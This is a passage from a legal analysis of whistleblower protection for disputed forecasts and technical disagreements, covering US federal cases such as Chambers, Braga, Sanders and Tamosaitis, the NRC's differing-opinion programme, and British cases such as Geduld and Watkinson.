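Every sentence that won protection described something that had already gone wrong, or summarised such a sentence. Chambers's predictions did not win protection, even the one with the gravest harm and the strongest words of probability, that the crisis would "almost surely" cost lives or a monument. The Board called it too speculative and "divorced from any additional information" by which anyone could judge it. Adding "almost surely" did not help, because Chambers gave no reason to share her confidence.

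The Board accepted that there might be a staffing level below which "reasonable predictions of likely harm could be made", but objected that nothing in Chambers's statements indicated a reasonable belief that the force had reached it. So her prediction was missing the number of officers the monuments needed and an account of what would go wrong with fewer. She had given both for the road, where the recommended number was four. Her email did mention that only two officers patrolled the parkways, but that could support a warning about drivers, not one about an attack on the Washington Monument.

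The Board also looked for support in Chambers's statements themselves, although the federal test would in principle have let her rely on staffing plans she never mentioned to Weatherly. In this respect the Board's reasoning is closer to the British approach.

The Washington Post published a column that month on how whistleblower laws could be "weak and occasionally bizarre", and it used the Board's sorting of her remarks as an example. The sorting follows from the factors, since a harm that has occurred scores as high as possible on both likelihood and timing, though the complaint is understandable. A police chief who says that drunk drivers are going free tells the public less about the worst that could happen than one who says that people will die.

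### What her expertise was worth

The court counted Chambers's knowledge of public safety and of the area in her favour when deciding whether she could reasonably believe that moving officers off the parkway caused the accidents. It also relied on Murphy's admission that a change in highway staffing could affect traffic safety. The Board reasoned similarly about the parks, finding that her experience made it reasonable to blame fewer patrols for the return of the drug dealers.

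However, Chambers had the same experience when she predicted deaths at the monuments, and the Board gave that prediction no weight. In these rulings, expertise supports the step from a reported fact to its cause or its danger, but does not replace the fact. Lewis and Bowers suggest that a qualified person's view may itself be information, even without supporting facts. That would have covered a police chief's prediction about her own force.

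### Reinstatement

Chambers still had to overcome the department's defence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Three charges remained, one over the disclosure about the budget and two over the quarrels with Murphy. Mayer had predicted in 2008 that sending the case back would be "merely an academic exercise" because those charges would be enough to justify the dismissal.

The Board found otherwise. Hoffman had testified that the budget figure, the security remarks and the disobedience together justified removal, but that without the security remarks he would probably have proposed a suspension and perhaps a less responsible job. Once those remarks could not be counted against her, his testimony no longer supported the dismissal. Murphy had taken no disciplinary action over the summer's quarrels until the article appeared. The Board also thought the department's evidence about the $8 million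 was weak, since the same reporter had written four days later that Chambers said the money "was needed", not that she had asked for it. It ordered the department to reinstate her with back pay and interest.

She returned to her job that month, Federal News Network reported in *The unusual case of the Park Police firing* (2011). Her lawyers estimated the back pay and legal fees at about $2 million.

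### Predictions that passed: Johnston and Braga

None of Chambers's predictions met the standard, so the best guide to a successful one is a footnote in the 2010 opinion, where the Federal Circuit listed four earlier disclosures that did. Two were about workers who were already ill or injured, one from missile residue and one from sandblasting, and the other two were forecasts.

Julie Johnston was a safety manager in the Energy Department's Office of Secure Transportation, which trains heavily armed staff to move nuclear weapons. As Courthouse News reported, her supervisors planned in January 2006 to take safety duties away from trained managers and give them to other employees, called Command Safety Representatives. Johnston objected that these people lacked the necessary education and experience. She warned that the proposed policy could lead to serious injuries in training exercises that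 the wrong people had reviewed. The court held in 2008 that her complaint was adequate because she had given detailed allegations about the rigours and risks of the training. It decided only that her allegations would be sufficient if she could prove them, so the Board had to hear her case.

*Braga v. Department of the Army*, which the Board decided in 1992, concerned a designer of body armour. The Army had told him how powerful a blast the armour had to withstand. He reported that real anti-personnel mines greatly exceeded that level, and that soldiers who relied on the armour would be "in grave danger of being killed or maimed". The Board ruled that his complaint was protected, and the Federal Circuit affirmed.

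Both forecasts start from a mismatch that someone could check at the time. Braga compared the strength of real mines with the strength in his instructions, and Johnston compared the training a job required with the training its new holders had. Neither needed to say when an injury would occur or who would be hurt. The exposure was also routine, because soldiers were going to meet mines and the armed staff were going to hold exercises. Braga's "grave danger" is the same kind of language as Chambers's "almost surely", but he supported it with a comparison that a reader could check.

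### Predictions that failed: Herman, Standley and Etzel

Richard Herman was the chief psychologist at a federal prison camp in Florida and coordinated its suicide-prevention programme. The camp had no room for watching suicidal prisoners and used one at a nearby military hospital under an informal agreement. In a July 1997 memorandum, he urged the associate warden to put the agreement in writing or build a room. Two months later the prison service moved him to another institution. In *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that the memorandum had not disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

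Herman argued that the hospital room might not be available if somebody "dropped the ball". The judges observed that he objected only to the agreement's informality, not to its substance or to the room. The camp had put nobody on suicide watch for at least three years, and he had identified no prisoner who needed it, nor any "specific and substantial likelihood" that one would. The danger he predicted required both a suicidal prisoner and a failure of the arrangement, and he offered evidence for neither. If he had reported that the hospital once turned a prisoner away, he would have had something like the mismatch in *Braga*.

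The 2008 opinion cited *Herman* for the proposition that "a danger only potentially arising in the future" is not protected. Read literally, this would exclude Johnston and Braga too, which goes further than *Herman* did. The court later put it more carefully in *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), writing that such a danger is unprotected if it is not substantial and specific.

*Standley* is the closest of these cases to a warning about catastrophe. Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Energy Department, worked on satellite instruments that detect nuclear explosions in space. He told his supervisor that the government needed to field a new version, and the supervisor considered cutting its funding. Standley argued that a cut would threaten the government's ability to detect nuclear detonations. The court treated most of the dispute as a matter of policy, because an interagency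 committee had discretion over how to maintain detection and the law placed the duty to maintain it on the Secretary of Defense.

On danger, the court endorsed the Board's finding that losing some ability to detect explosions could affect public safety, but that Standley had alleged no "quantifiable potential harm or likelihood of harm". He had therefore shown no more than a possibility at "an undefined point in the future". He did not challenge the finding on appeal, and the ruling is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels. Still, the Board wanted quantities from Standley, although Chambers had won in 2010 with the word "increased".

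Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician and epidemiologist, directed the Environmental Protection Agency's office for children's health. In October 2018, after the agency had placed her on leave, she said on television that a national strategy to remove lead from children's surroundings had stalled, and that as a result "our kids will continue to be poisoned". The agency gave her an unsatisfactory performance rating the next month, and later cut her pay and moved her to a lower-graded job. In *Etzel v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), also nonprecedential, the Federal Circuit held that her television remarks were not detailed enough to be protected.

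Nobody disputed that lead poisoning is a substantial harm, and the court accepted that Etzel had specified who was being harmed and by what. But she had not named a particular action that the strategy or new regulations could have included, so the judges classed her remarks as general criticism of policy. They placed her remarks between the two examples in the 1978 Senate report they quoted, the general complaint about the environment and the engineer's warning about a reactor's inadequate cooling system.

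The result fits badly with the 2008 passage. If likelihood and timing determine specificity, a continuing harm to children should be about as specific as a danger can be. Etzel lost because her remarks were not specific in the other sense, which concerns particular persons, places and things. The most sensible reading is that the court wanted to know what the agency had left out, so that someone could judge how much harm the omission would do. Lead was already poisoning children before the strategy stalled, and her remarks did not separate the harm the agency could have prevented from the rest.

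### A small chance of a thousand deaths

The factors can rank dangers differently from a calculation of expected harm. Suppose that a federal engineer reports a 1 per cent chance each year that a dam will collapse and kill 1,000 people. A police commander reports that a cut in patrols is 95 per cent likely to cause more crashes on a parkway, with two more deaths a year. Expected deaths are the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

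- Dam: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths a year
- Parkway: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 deaths a year

By this measure, the dam is about five times as dangerous. Even if the engineer has overestimated the risk fivefold and the true chance is 0.2 per cent, the dam is still slightly more dangerous.

Under the court's factors, the parkway warning is stronger on likelihood and timing, and the dam warning is stronger only on the nature of the harm. Likelihood and timing bear on whether a danger is specific, while the thousand deaths bear on whether it is substantial, and the statute requires both. If a court treats these as separate requirements, the engineer may fail on specificity before the court considers how many people live below the dam.

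The timing of the harm is easy to misjudge. With a 1 per cent chance of collapse each year, the dam has a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of collapsing within ten years and a 26 per cent chance within thirty. It has about an even chance of standing for 68 years. Yet the people below it face the same risk this year as in any other year that it stands. The first year is the most likely year of collapse, because the dam can collapse in a later year only if it survives until then. A court that treated this constant risk as remote would be mistaking uncertainty about when the harm will happen for evidence that it will happen late.

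A disclosure of a severe danger may be protected even if the danger is unlikely. The 2008 opinion denies protection to dangers that arise only under "speculative or improbable conditions", but the court presented the factors as guides, and neither the 2008 nor the 2010 opinion sets a minimum probability. The Senate's own example of a protected disclosure gives the engineer stronger support. A reactor with an inadequate cooling system will probably not melt down in any given year. Congress evidently thought the employee who reports it should have protection, and the reason can only be what would happen if the system failed.

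The example also suggests that courts can reconcile the two ideas by asking whether the claimed defect is speculative, not whether disaster is likely in a given year. The cooling system is inadequate now, and an inspector can confirm it, even though the accident that would expose it is improbable. Braga's armour was likewise too weak on the day he complained, whatever the odds that a particular soldier would step on a mine. Under this test, the dam engineer qualifies when she can show, for example, that the spillway cannot carry a flood of a size that the river has produced before. If "speculative" applied to the annual odds of disaster instead, she would lose, and by the same logic the reactor engineer should lose too.

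There is a respectable argument for the court's preference. The commander's superiors can count crashes and learn within a few months whether she was right. The engineer could watch her dam for a whole career and probably see no failure, whether her 1 per cent estimate was sound or invented. A legal test that gave heavy weight to deaths would reward employees for imagining larger disasters, because a death toll ten times larger would offset a probability ten times smaller.

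But that is a reason to examine where the probability came from, which the reasonable-belief test already requires. A strict rule on likelihood would also give the least protection to the warnings that matter most. Frequent harms leave records that outsiders can find, such as accident reports, but before a rare disaster, an insider's analysis may be the only evidence available to them. In *Standley*, the Board faulted the employee for giving no quantities, yet an honest figure of 1 per cent would give the agency a reason to call the danger improbable.

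### When suppression is the fact reported

Section 110 of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 gives federal scientists a partial way around the problem. It protects an employee who discloses what she reasonably believes is evidence of censorship of research, analysis or technical information, and defines censorship as any effort to distort, misrepresent or suppress such material. An EPA message to staff lists "censorship related to scientific research or analysis" separately from the five familiar kinds of wrongdoing.

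Unlike the item on that list, the statute also requires the employee to reasonably believe that the censorship is causing, or will cause, a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger.

Suppose the dam engineer's report gives the 1 per cent figure, and her manager changes it to "negligible" before sending the report to Congress. She can now disclose an event, and her evidence is the draft, the final version and perhaps the email in which he told her to accept the change. A tribunal can establish all this without knowing anything about dams. It still has to decide whether the manager was distorting her analysis or correcting it, but it can ask ordinary questions, such as whether he gave a technical reason or consulted another engineer.

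If danger is the only wrong she relies on, the condition makes her claim depend on the forecast again, because she must show a reasonable belief that hiding the figure endangers the public in a substantial and specific way. She is better off if she can rely on another listed wrong. If a law required the agency to report the risk accurately, or if the manager altered the figure to protect a contractor he favoured, her claim does not depend on whether 1 per cent is high enough.

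The provision does not apply when a manager reads the forecast, leaves it intact and rejects it. Pierce's memorandum about saccharin reached the whole loperamide team, and her supervisor simply disagreed with it. Even if she had worked for the government, she would have had no censorship to report.

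## Sanders and Tamosaitis: disagreement over technical severity in nuclear work

In many technical disputes the two sides have the same facts but disagree about how serious they are, as Grace Pierce and her supervisor did over saccharin. Engineers at American nuclear sites often have such disagreements, because operators must record possible safety problems and managers then decide how much effort each one deserves. Two men in Washington State sued after disputes like this. David Sanders objected to the severity grade his colleagues gave a report about an access badge, and in 2016 an appeals court held that the law did not protect his objection. Walter Tamosaitis objected to the decision to close a design problem at a plant for treating radioactive waste. The same court revived his lawsuit in 2014, and he later settled for $4.1 million.

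### What the Energy Reorganization Act protects

Both men relied on the whistleblower section of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, 42 U.S.C. 5851. Under it, a nuclear employer may not punish employees who tell the employer about an "alleged violation" of that Act or the Atomic Energy Act, refuse to take part in an illegal practice after identifying the illegality, testify before Congress or in an official proceeding, or start such a proceeding. A catch-all clause also protects employees who assist or participate "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the two Acts.

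Courts applying the list ask whether the employee's conduct was closely enough connected with safety. The list does not include the word "information", which the federal employees' statute and the British one both depend on, or set a threshold like "substantial and specific danger". In *David Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated its older view that the Act protects workers from retaliation "based on their concerns for safety and quality", and a concern can be an opinion. The rules on causation and the employer's defence are the same as in Teresa Chambers's case.

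The Ninth Circuit discussed two earlier cases from the Eleventh Circuit. In one, a carpenter disagreed with his foreman about how to measure radioactive contamination on tools, and took the dispute to the foreman's supervisor. The court protected him because he had raised "particular, repeated concerns about safety procedures" rather than general inquiries. In the other, the court protected a foreman who took his ironworkers' complaint about a new fire-safety duty to the plant's fire marshal and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power. Both men thought an established way of working was unsafe, and neither had uncovered a hidden hazard.

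### The "Charlie" report

Sanders was a maintenance manager at Energy Northwest's nuclear power plant in Richland. Workers there write a condition report when they think someone may have broken a safety procedure. A group of managers from several departments then judges how serious the problem is and grades it Alpha (the most serious), Bravo, Charlie or Delta. The grade determines how much work follows.

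In October 2010 Sanders learned that several contractors in his department had missed the seven-day deadline for returning their access badges after finishing their jobs. The managers graded the report about them a Bravo. Sanders and the head of security, Bruce Pease, each wanted to run the investigation, and after a heated discussion management gave it to Sanders. About two weeks later the security department received a report about one former employee who had missed the same deadline. The group first graded it a Bravo, but Pease argued for a Charlie and management agreed.

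Sanders wanted to keep the Bravo, and he and Pease could not agree. The next day he told the plant manager that he disagreed with "their standards", which he called "lower standards than what we're expecting from the plant". He ended, "I'll let it go as a Charlie, but I'm not in agreement."

Energy Northwest dismissed Sanders in April 2011, after nineteen years. It said he had improperly approved travel and daily expense payments to the father of his daughter's child. He said the real reason was his objection to the grade. A district judge ended the case before trial, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one.

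Judge Leavy, writing for the majority, contrasted Sanders with the carpenter and the ironworker, who had raised "first-hand safety concerns". Sanders had not written the condition reports and knew about the missing badges only from them. His employer already knew about the problem and was correcting it. Nothing in the record suggested that a Charlie would go uncorrected, or that management had concealed or neglected a hazard. Leavy added that the grades came from the managers' "collaborative opinions", and that the plant had a way of resolving their disagreements. On these facts, he concluded, a "single expression of a difference of opinion" about one existing report lacked a sufficient link to "a concrete, ongoing safety concern".

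There is a practical argument for this result. Managers who grade reports routinely disagree, and if every losing vote counted as whistleblowing, most of them would soon have a potential retaliation claim. But the court did not need to define protected conduct narrowly to protect employers from weak claims, because under the Act Energy Northwest could have defended itself by proving that it would have dismissed Sanders over the payments anyway.

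A report about access to a nuclear plant can be protected. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear & Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the department's review board ruled in 2003 for an employee who had reported a supervisor's attempt to blackmail him over falsified access clearances. The employee's department was the plant's first line of defence against unauthorised entry. Sanders could have made a similar connection to safety by explaining what the holder of an unreturned badge might do, or which checks a Charlie would omit. Instead, he compared two standards for the plant manager without naming the danger of the lower one.

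### The dissent and the Sixth Circuit's "typically"

Judge Graber, dissenting, thought the majority had added conditions to section 5851. The statute does not require that management have ignored a problem, or that the problem be concrete and ongoing, before an employee can complain about it. In her view, "insisting on a faster or more complete solution" to a known safety problem falls plainly within the catch-all clause. The carpenter's case supports her, because his employer had already identified the contamination and he was objecting to how it handled the risk.

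Graber also checked the source of the "concrete, ongoing" standard. The majority had cited the Sixth Circuit's *American Nuclear Resources Inc v. United States Department of Labor* (1998), which concerned Gregory Sprague, a technician who kept track of tools around a reactor in Michigan. In March 1992 radiation protection workers waited too long before spraying the walls of the reactor cavity, and airborne particles contaminated him. He complained to his supervisor about "the stupid RP's not knowing what they were doing". During a body scan the next day he became upset with the same workers, and afterwards he asked for a copy of the results. His employer dismissed him less than two weeks after he started the job, citing how he got on with people.

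The Secretary of Labor ruled for Sprague, but the Sixth Circuit reversed. It held that an employee's acts must "implicate safety definitively and specifically". The court wrote that in earlier successful cases the employee had "typically" alleged a concern that was "both concrete and continuing", whereas Sprague had complained about an isolated incident. Graber pointed out that "typically" describes past cases and does not set a requirement. The Sixth Circuit had also said that a single act can qualify if it is closely enough connected with safety.

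Her reading of the text is better, and another line in the Sixth Circuit's opinion also helps Sanders. The judges noted that Sprague had never alleged that his employer was ignoring safety procedures or "assuming unacceptable risks". Whether a risk is unacceptable is a value judgement, so they apparently thought a value judgement could help an employee if it was about a safety practice. Sanders came closer to this than Sprague, because he said the plant was applying too low a standard.

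Graber also objected to how the majority treated the evidence. Because there had been no trial, the court had to read the facts in Sanders's favour, yet the majority stressed that he had "let it go". She thought he had stopped trying to change the grade but still maintained his complaint about the plant's standards. She cited Pease's remark, "That's twice and I owe you one", and found Pease's part in the case and the timing of the company's investigation suspicious. She thought a jury could have found that the dispute contributed to Sanders's dismissal.

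The full court declined to rehear the case in March 2016. Pillsbury (2016), a law firm writing for an association of people who run employee-concerns programmes, advised employers to document safety issues properly and address them promptly, because a court would then be less likely to protect someone who "merely disagreed with the level of emphasis" management placed on an issue. The advice encourages good record-keeping. But when a plant records its problems thoroughly, its employees have fewer new facts to report, and more of their remaining objections will concern severity, where the ruling makes protection less likely. A researcher at an AI company who thinks that colleagues have underrated a test result they have all read would be in much the same position as Sanders.

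Leavy limited his conclusion with the words "under these facts", but the Ninth Circuit has since stated the requirement more generally. In *Nelson v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2017), an unpublished decision about another Energy Northwest employee, the court wrote that conduct "must have" a sufficient link to a concrete, ongoing safety concern. The employee would have lost under almost any test, because he had raised no safety issue.

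### Tamosaitis and the mixing tanks

The Hanford site, where reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons for over forty years, stores 53 million gallons of high-level waste in underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would seal the waste in glass, and Bechtel subcontracted some of the work to a subsidiary of the engineering company URS. Some parts of the plant would have to run for forty years without maintenance, so a design error could be very hard to fix. The worst possible outcome was a criticality accident, a nuclear chain reaction in the plutonium or enriched uranium.

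Tamosaitis, the plant's research and technology manager, led a study that listed 28 technical issues. By October 2009 the project had closed 27 of them, meaning that it treated them as resolved. The last, known as M3, concerned the mixing of waste in some of the tanks. According to *Tamosaitis v. URS, Inc* (2014), he wanted until September 2010 to solve it, but Bechtel stood to lose a $6 million fee if the issue was still open after June. The Ninth Circuit took this background from his complaint, so it was not a finding of fact.

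Bechtel announced that it would close M3 by June. Tamosaitis took a list of fifty environmental and safety concerns to a meeting that Bechtel hosted, and sent the same list to Bill Gay, a URS manager on the project. He also emailed several consultants, hoping they would oppose the closure. On 1 July Bechtel's project director wrote to Gay, "Walt is killing us. Get him in your corporate office today." Gay replied that Tamosaitis would be gone the next day. On 2 July URS took his badge and phone, sent him off the site, and put him in a basement office elsewhere with nobody to supervise.

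The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought Bechtel alone was responsible for the removal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that an employer that removes a worker to satisfy a customer, knowing that the customer wants to punish him for whistleblowing, can be liable even if it has no ill will toward him. URS argued that its contract let Bechtel demand the removal of any "objectionable" employee, but the judges read that word as referring to the quality of an employee's work. They sent the claim against the URS subsidiary back for a jury trial and upheld the dismissal of the Energy Department and the parent company on procedural grounds.

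The judges did not decide whether the Act protected Tamosaitis's objections. They wrote in their 2014 opinion that the subsidiary had "stipulated in the district court", or formally agreed, that he engaged in protected activity and suffered retaliation for it. The subsidiary disputed only its own responsibility. In March 2015 the Ninth Circuit replaced "stipulated in the district court" with "assumed". Under either wording, nobody had asked the judges to rule on the content of the fifty points, and they did not analyse it. The opinion refers to his "protected airing of public safety concerns", but only while interpreting the contract.

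No jury heard Tamosaitis's case either. URS laid him off in 2013, and in August 2015 AECOM, which had bought URS, settled for $4.1 million. The Los Angeles Times (2015) described the sum as among the largest known payments to a whistleblower in the Energy Department's waste clean-up. Type Investigations' *Hanford Whistleblower Vindicated, Receives $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015) reported that AECOM admitted no wrongdoing. ENR's *AECOM-URS Settles DOE Site Whistleblower Suit in $4-Million Pact* (2015) reported that Tamosaitis had convinced federal officials of major flaws in the plant's design and construction, and that work on the plant stopped in 2012. This supports his engineering judgement, though a test of reasonable belief would not have required him to be right.

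### What separates the two disputes

Only Sanders's case produced a ruling on protected activity, so a useful comparison requires assuming that URS had contested the point in Tamosaitis's case and that the court had applied the reasoning it later used against Sanders.

If disputing the seriousness of a known problem is never protected, Tamosaitis would have needed to show that some of the fifty points were new. URS and Bechtel already knew about the M3 issue, which his own study had listed, and the project had a process for resolving it. A better test is what would have happened if everyone had ignored the objection. At Energy Northwest, the managers disagreed about how much effort to spend on a lapse that they all intended to correct. Bechtel was about to stop work on M3, so on Tamosaitis's account an unsolved problem would have stayed in the design. This test also explains the carpenter's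 case, because without his complaint the foreman would have kept measuring contamination the same way.

The written list would have helped Tamosaitis, but less than it might seem. A reader can check fifty stated concerns, and a court can use them to judge whether their author was reasonable. They also make it hard for an employer to deny knowing that he was raising a safety issue. But repeating a concern does not change what it shows, and fifty vague worries might connect less firmly with safety than one precise sentence. Sanders also objected more than once, at the morning meeting, in his talks with Pease and to the plant manager, so "single expression" undercounts his objections.

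The hazards differed greatly in size, since one case involved a single badge and the other a possible nuclear chain reaction. The Act sets no minimum severity, but the words "concrete, ongoing" make something like the likelihood and timing factors from Chambers's case relevant. Those words fit the badge better, because an unreturned badge is a lapse that exists today, whereas in July 2010 the waste plant was unfinished and any accident was years away. If "ongoing" refers to the harm, Tamosaitis would have had the weaker claim. His claim is stronger if it refers to the defect, because the flaw he alleged was already in the design. That reading also protects the engineer who reports a reactor with an inadequate cooling system.

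### The NRC's programme for differing professional opinions

Section 5851 protects a disagreement only if it is closely enough connected with safety. The NRC has a procedure that accepts disagreement as such, but it is only for the NRC's own staff and contractors, so neither Sanders nor Tamosaitis could have used it. In the City of Tshwane case, a South African court interpreted the law in a way comparable to the NRC's approach, treating a professional's disagreement as itself information.

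A 2015 edition of the agency's directive, NRC (2015), described a differing professional opinion as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that departs from an established one. The current version, NRC (2023), covers technical, legal and policy issues related to the agency's mission. Any employee may file, including managers, and so may contractors. The exceptions are the commissioners and certain staff in confidential or policy-making posts. The procedure has several steps:

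1. The employee raises the matter informally with a supervisor, which the agency expects to resolve most disagreements. If the disputed document is still a draft, she can use a separate non-concurrence process.
2. Once the agency has an established position, she files a form with the manager of the programme. If she wants confidentiality, a manager can file it in her place.
3. The programme manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement check that the filing qualifies, and assign it to the head of an office or region.
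4. The agency appoints a panel of employees who know the subject, after consulting her on its membership.
5. The panel reports its conclusions to the office head, who gives her a written decision with reasons and sets dates for any follow-up. The goal is to finish within 135 business days.
6. She may appeal to the agency's executive director or, for offices that report directly to the commissioners, to the Commission. The goal for an appeal is 77 business days.

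A dispute that uses the full time at both stages takes 212 business days, or about ten months. Managers can act sooner if a filing appears to have immediate safety significance.

The directive forbids reprisals by managers or colleagues and bars managers from counting a filing against anyone in a performance appraisal. Managers must also give employees working time to prepare their submissions, and must respond to allegations of reprisal, for example by referring them to the agency's Inspector General. In return, the employee must carry out the work that follows from the final decision even if she still disagrees. This answers the fear of "chaos" in Pierce's case, because a dissenter gets a hearing and written reasons but no power to stop the project.

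The protection is agency policy, however. If managers punished an employee anyway, she would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes for an enforceable remedy, and those cover less than the programme does. An NRC engineer may file an opinion against a policy merely because she thinks it unwise, but the federal employees' statute does not cover such an opinion.

Two disputes show the kind of disagreement that the programme handles. In November 2008 Leeds, an office director, appointed three people to examine an employee's objection to how staff were closing a generic safety issue (Leeds 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). Like Tamosaitis, the employee was contesting a closure. By July 2009 Leeds was writing a statement for the appeal, according to a list of the case documents (NRC 2010), so the panel's review and the first decision took about eight months.

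The other concerned the Palo Verde power station, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. Lochbaum (2017) recounted in *NRC's Decision Making*, a critical post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the licence allowed ten days of operation with one generator out of service. The NRC approved the owner's requests to continue for 21 days and then 62, and agency staff filed differing opinions against the approvals. Everybody knew that the generator was broken, and the dispute was about how much risk the delay added, much like the argument over a Bravo and a Charlie but with far more at stake.

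Evidence about how well the programme works is mostly indirect. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* audited it in 2000, and the next year the agency's executive director set up a special panel to evaluate its effectiveness. In 2018 the agency commissioned a study of reprisal and its "chilling effect", and in 2019 it drew up recommendations to address the concerns that staff raised most often. The 2023 directive added new time limits and a faster way to resolve disputes. The number of reviews suggests that the agency takes the programme seriously, and also that employees have repeatedly found it slow or risky to use.

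The NRC is now also under pressure to decide faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, wrote in its *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) that the agency must hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources". A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to cap licensing decisions on new reactors at 18 months, and in February 2026 the agency announced a reorganisation to speed up its work, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Waiting for ten months of review and appeal would use more than half of an 18-month limit, but if the agency didn't wait, the employee might win her argument after the reactor had its licence.

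## Geduld, Watkinson and Kilraine: information and allegation in British law

The nuclear statute that David Sanders relied on protects concerns, so the judges in his case asked how closely his concern was connected with safety. British law instead protects a "disclosure of information", and for most of a decade many tribunals treated allegations as if they could not also be information. If a worker's words looked like an allegation, the claim could fail before the tribunal heard any evidence. The Court of Appeal rejected that approach in 2018, although the worker who brought the appeal still lost.

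Employment tribunals hear the evidence in these cases and decide the facts. The Employment Appeal Tribunal corrects their errors of law, and the Court of Appeal hears further appeals.

### The solicitors' letter and the dirty ward

Geduld was a director, shareholder and employee of an insurance broker, Cavendish Munro. His two fellow directors removed him from the board, and a month of negotiations failed. In February 2008 his solicitors sent them a "without prejudice" letter, the kind lawyers write to reach a settlement. It claimed he was an oppressed minority shareholder, mentioned "a number of issues" with a backdated shareholders' agreement, and said his claims were very likely to succeed in court. The firm dismissed him immediately. He had worked there for less than a year, too short to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, so he argued that the letter was a protected disclosure.

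The employment tribunal agreed with Geduld, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal did not. In *Cavendish Munro Professional Risks Management Ltd v Geduld*, decided in August 2009 and reported in 2010, Mrs Justice Slade held that giving information means conveying facts. In her hospital example, a worker who says "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, but one who says "you are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" makes an allegation. She found support in section 43F of the Employment Rights Act, on reports to regulators, which mentions both "information" and "any allegation contained in it". She concluded that Geduld's letter only stated his position in a negotiation.

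The result in Geduld is easy to defend. Lewis and Bowers think the letter conveyed at least the fact that someone had backdated the agreement, but they accept that a bargaining letter is very different from a worker raising an alarm. The hospital example caused more trouble. If the hospital denies that the wards are dirty, the sentence about cleaning is an allegation too. The more useful difference is that a manager can check whether the wards are dirty, but would not know where to start with the bare accusation. The example gave tribunals little help with expert judgements or forecasts, because neither sentence is one.

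Lawyers nevertheless took a rule from *Geduld*, which McFarlane (2009), in *Whistleblowing*, summarised for practitioners as "It is not enough to make an allegation." In 2011 the Employment Appeal Tribunal applied *Geduld* in *Freeman v Ultra Green Group Ltd* and held that what a worker had said at a meeting was not information. In a 2013 case, *Greenly v Future Network Solutions Ltd*, a tribunal had struck out part of a claim on written arguments alone because it saw "no disclosure of information". The appeal judges reversed that order because the tribunal had made no findings about what the worker might have communicated. The distinction between information and allegation was probably popular because it let tribunals classify a sentence on paper and avoid the longer inquiry into what the worker knew.

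### Goode: disgust at a proposal

*Goode v Marks & Spencer Plc* (2010) is the clearest British example of a value judgement that failed to qualify for protection. Goode had worked for the retailer for almost 25 years. In July 2008 it proposed to cut its redundancy payments from 2.5 times the statutory formula to twice the formula, and the maximum payment from 70 weeks' salary to 52. On 30 July Goode told his line manager that the proposals were "disgusting" and asked him what he thought. In August he emailed *The Times* about them, and the company dismissed him.

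The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that Goode's remark to the manager was, at most, information about his state of mind. The judges then read it together with the written proposal, which both men knew about. Even so, nobody could reasonably have thought that the document showed a likely breach of a legal obligation, because the scheme was discretionary and the company was consulting staff representatives before changing it. Goode's opinion added only that he disliked a plan the company was free to adopt.

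The email to *The Times* had more in it. The judges divided the passages he relied on into two groups:

- **Information:** the company had announced proposals to reduce redundancy benefits, wanted them to take effect on 1 September, and would consult the elected staff groups.
- **Opinion or belief:** people would inevitably speculate that redundancies would follow, the staff groups were unlikely to be able to resist, and many staff would lose their jobs with smaller payments.

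Most of the statements in the second group are forecasts. The judges rejected the claim mainly because nothing in the email pointed to a breach of the law, and they did not say that a forecast can never count. But classifying these statements as opinions may have mattered to one of Goode's arguments. An employer planning at least 100 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days had to start consulting 90 days before the first dismissal, and the company's timetable allowed only about 50. The judges answered that this duty applies only when an employer proposes to dismiss people, and that nothing in the "information" suggested such a proposal. Goode had written that many staff would be made redundant, but that sentence was on the list of opinions. His argument would have been stronger if he had given a reason for his prediction, such as a manager's remark about job cuts.

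Goode's claim about the newspaper required him to have already given his employer substantially the same information. Telling a manager that he was disgusted did not meet that condition.

### Watkinson and Anastasiou: opinions that passed

John Watkinson was chief executive of the Royal Cornwall Hospitals NHS Trust. Regional health authorities wanted to move surgery for a rare group of cancers from Truro to Plymouth, because national guidance favoured centres that treated more patients. The Truro hospital saw about 25 a year, while a centre that met the guidance could expect about 50. Many people in Cornwall objected to the distance. Watkinson thought the public had a right to be consulted before any decision, but the regional authority that supervised his trust disagreed. A surgeon's notes of a meeting in May 2008 recorded the authority's chief executive as saying that the "whole of Cornwall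 can sign petition but won't change outcome".

The trust asked a barrister, David Lock, for advice. He wrote that both the trust and the local body that commissioned health care would act unlawfully if they moved the surgery without consulting first. Watkinson presented this advice to his board in a confidential session on 5 August 2008. The board dismissed him the following April, and the employment tribunal found that it had done so under pressure from the regional authority, because of what he had told the board.

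On appeal, the trust relied on *Geduld* to argue that Watkinson had conveyed no facts. It also pointed to the minutes, which recorded him saying only that the trust had a responsibility to take part in the consultation. In *Royal Cornwall Hospitals NHS Trust v Watkinson* (2011), the Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that he had given information about what the trust and the commissioning body had to do to comply with the law, and that this was not an allegation. The judges then asked whether the advice tended to show that a breach was *likely*. Lock's advice said only what would follow if the authorities went ahead without consulting. For evidence that they might do so, the judges looked at the months of pressure before the meeting, which the board knew about and Watkinson did not have to repeat.

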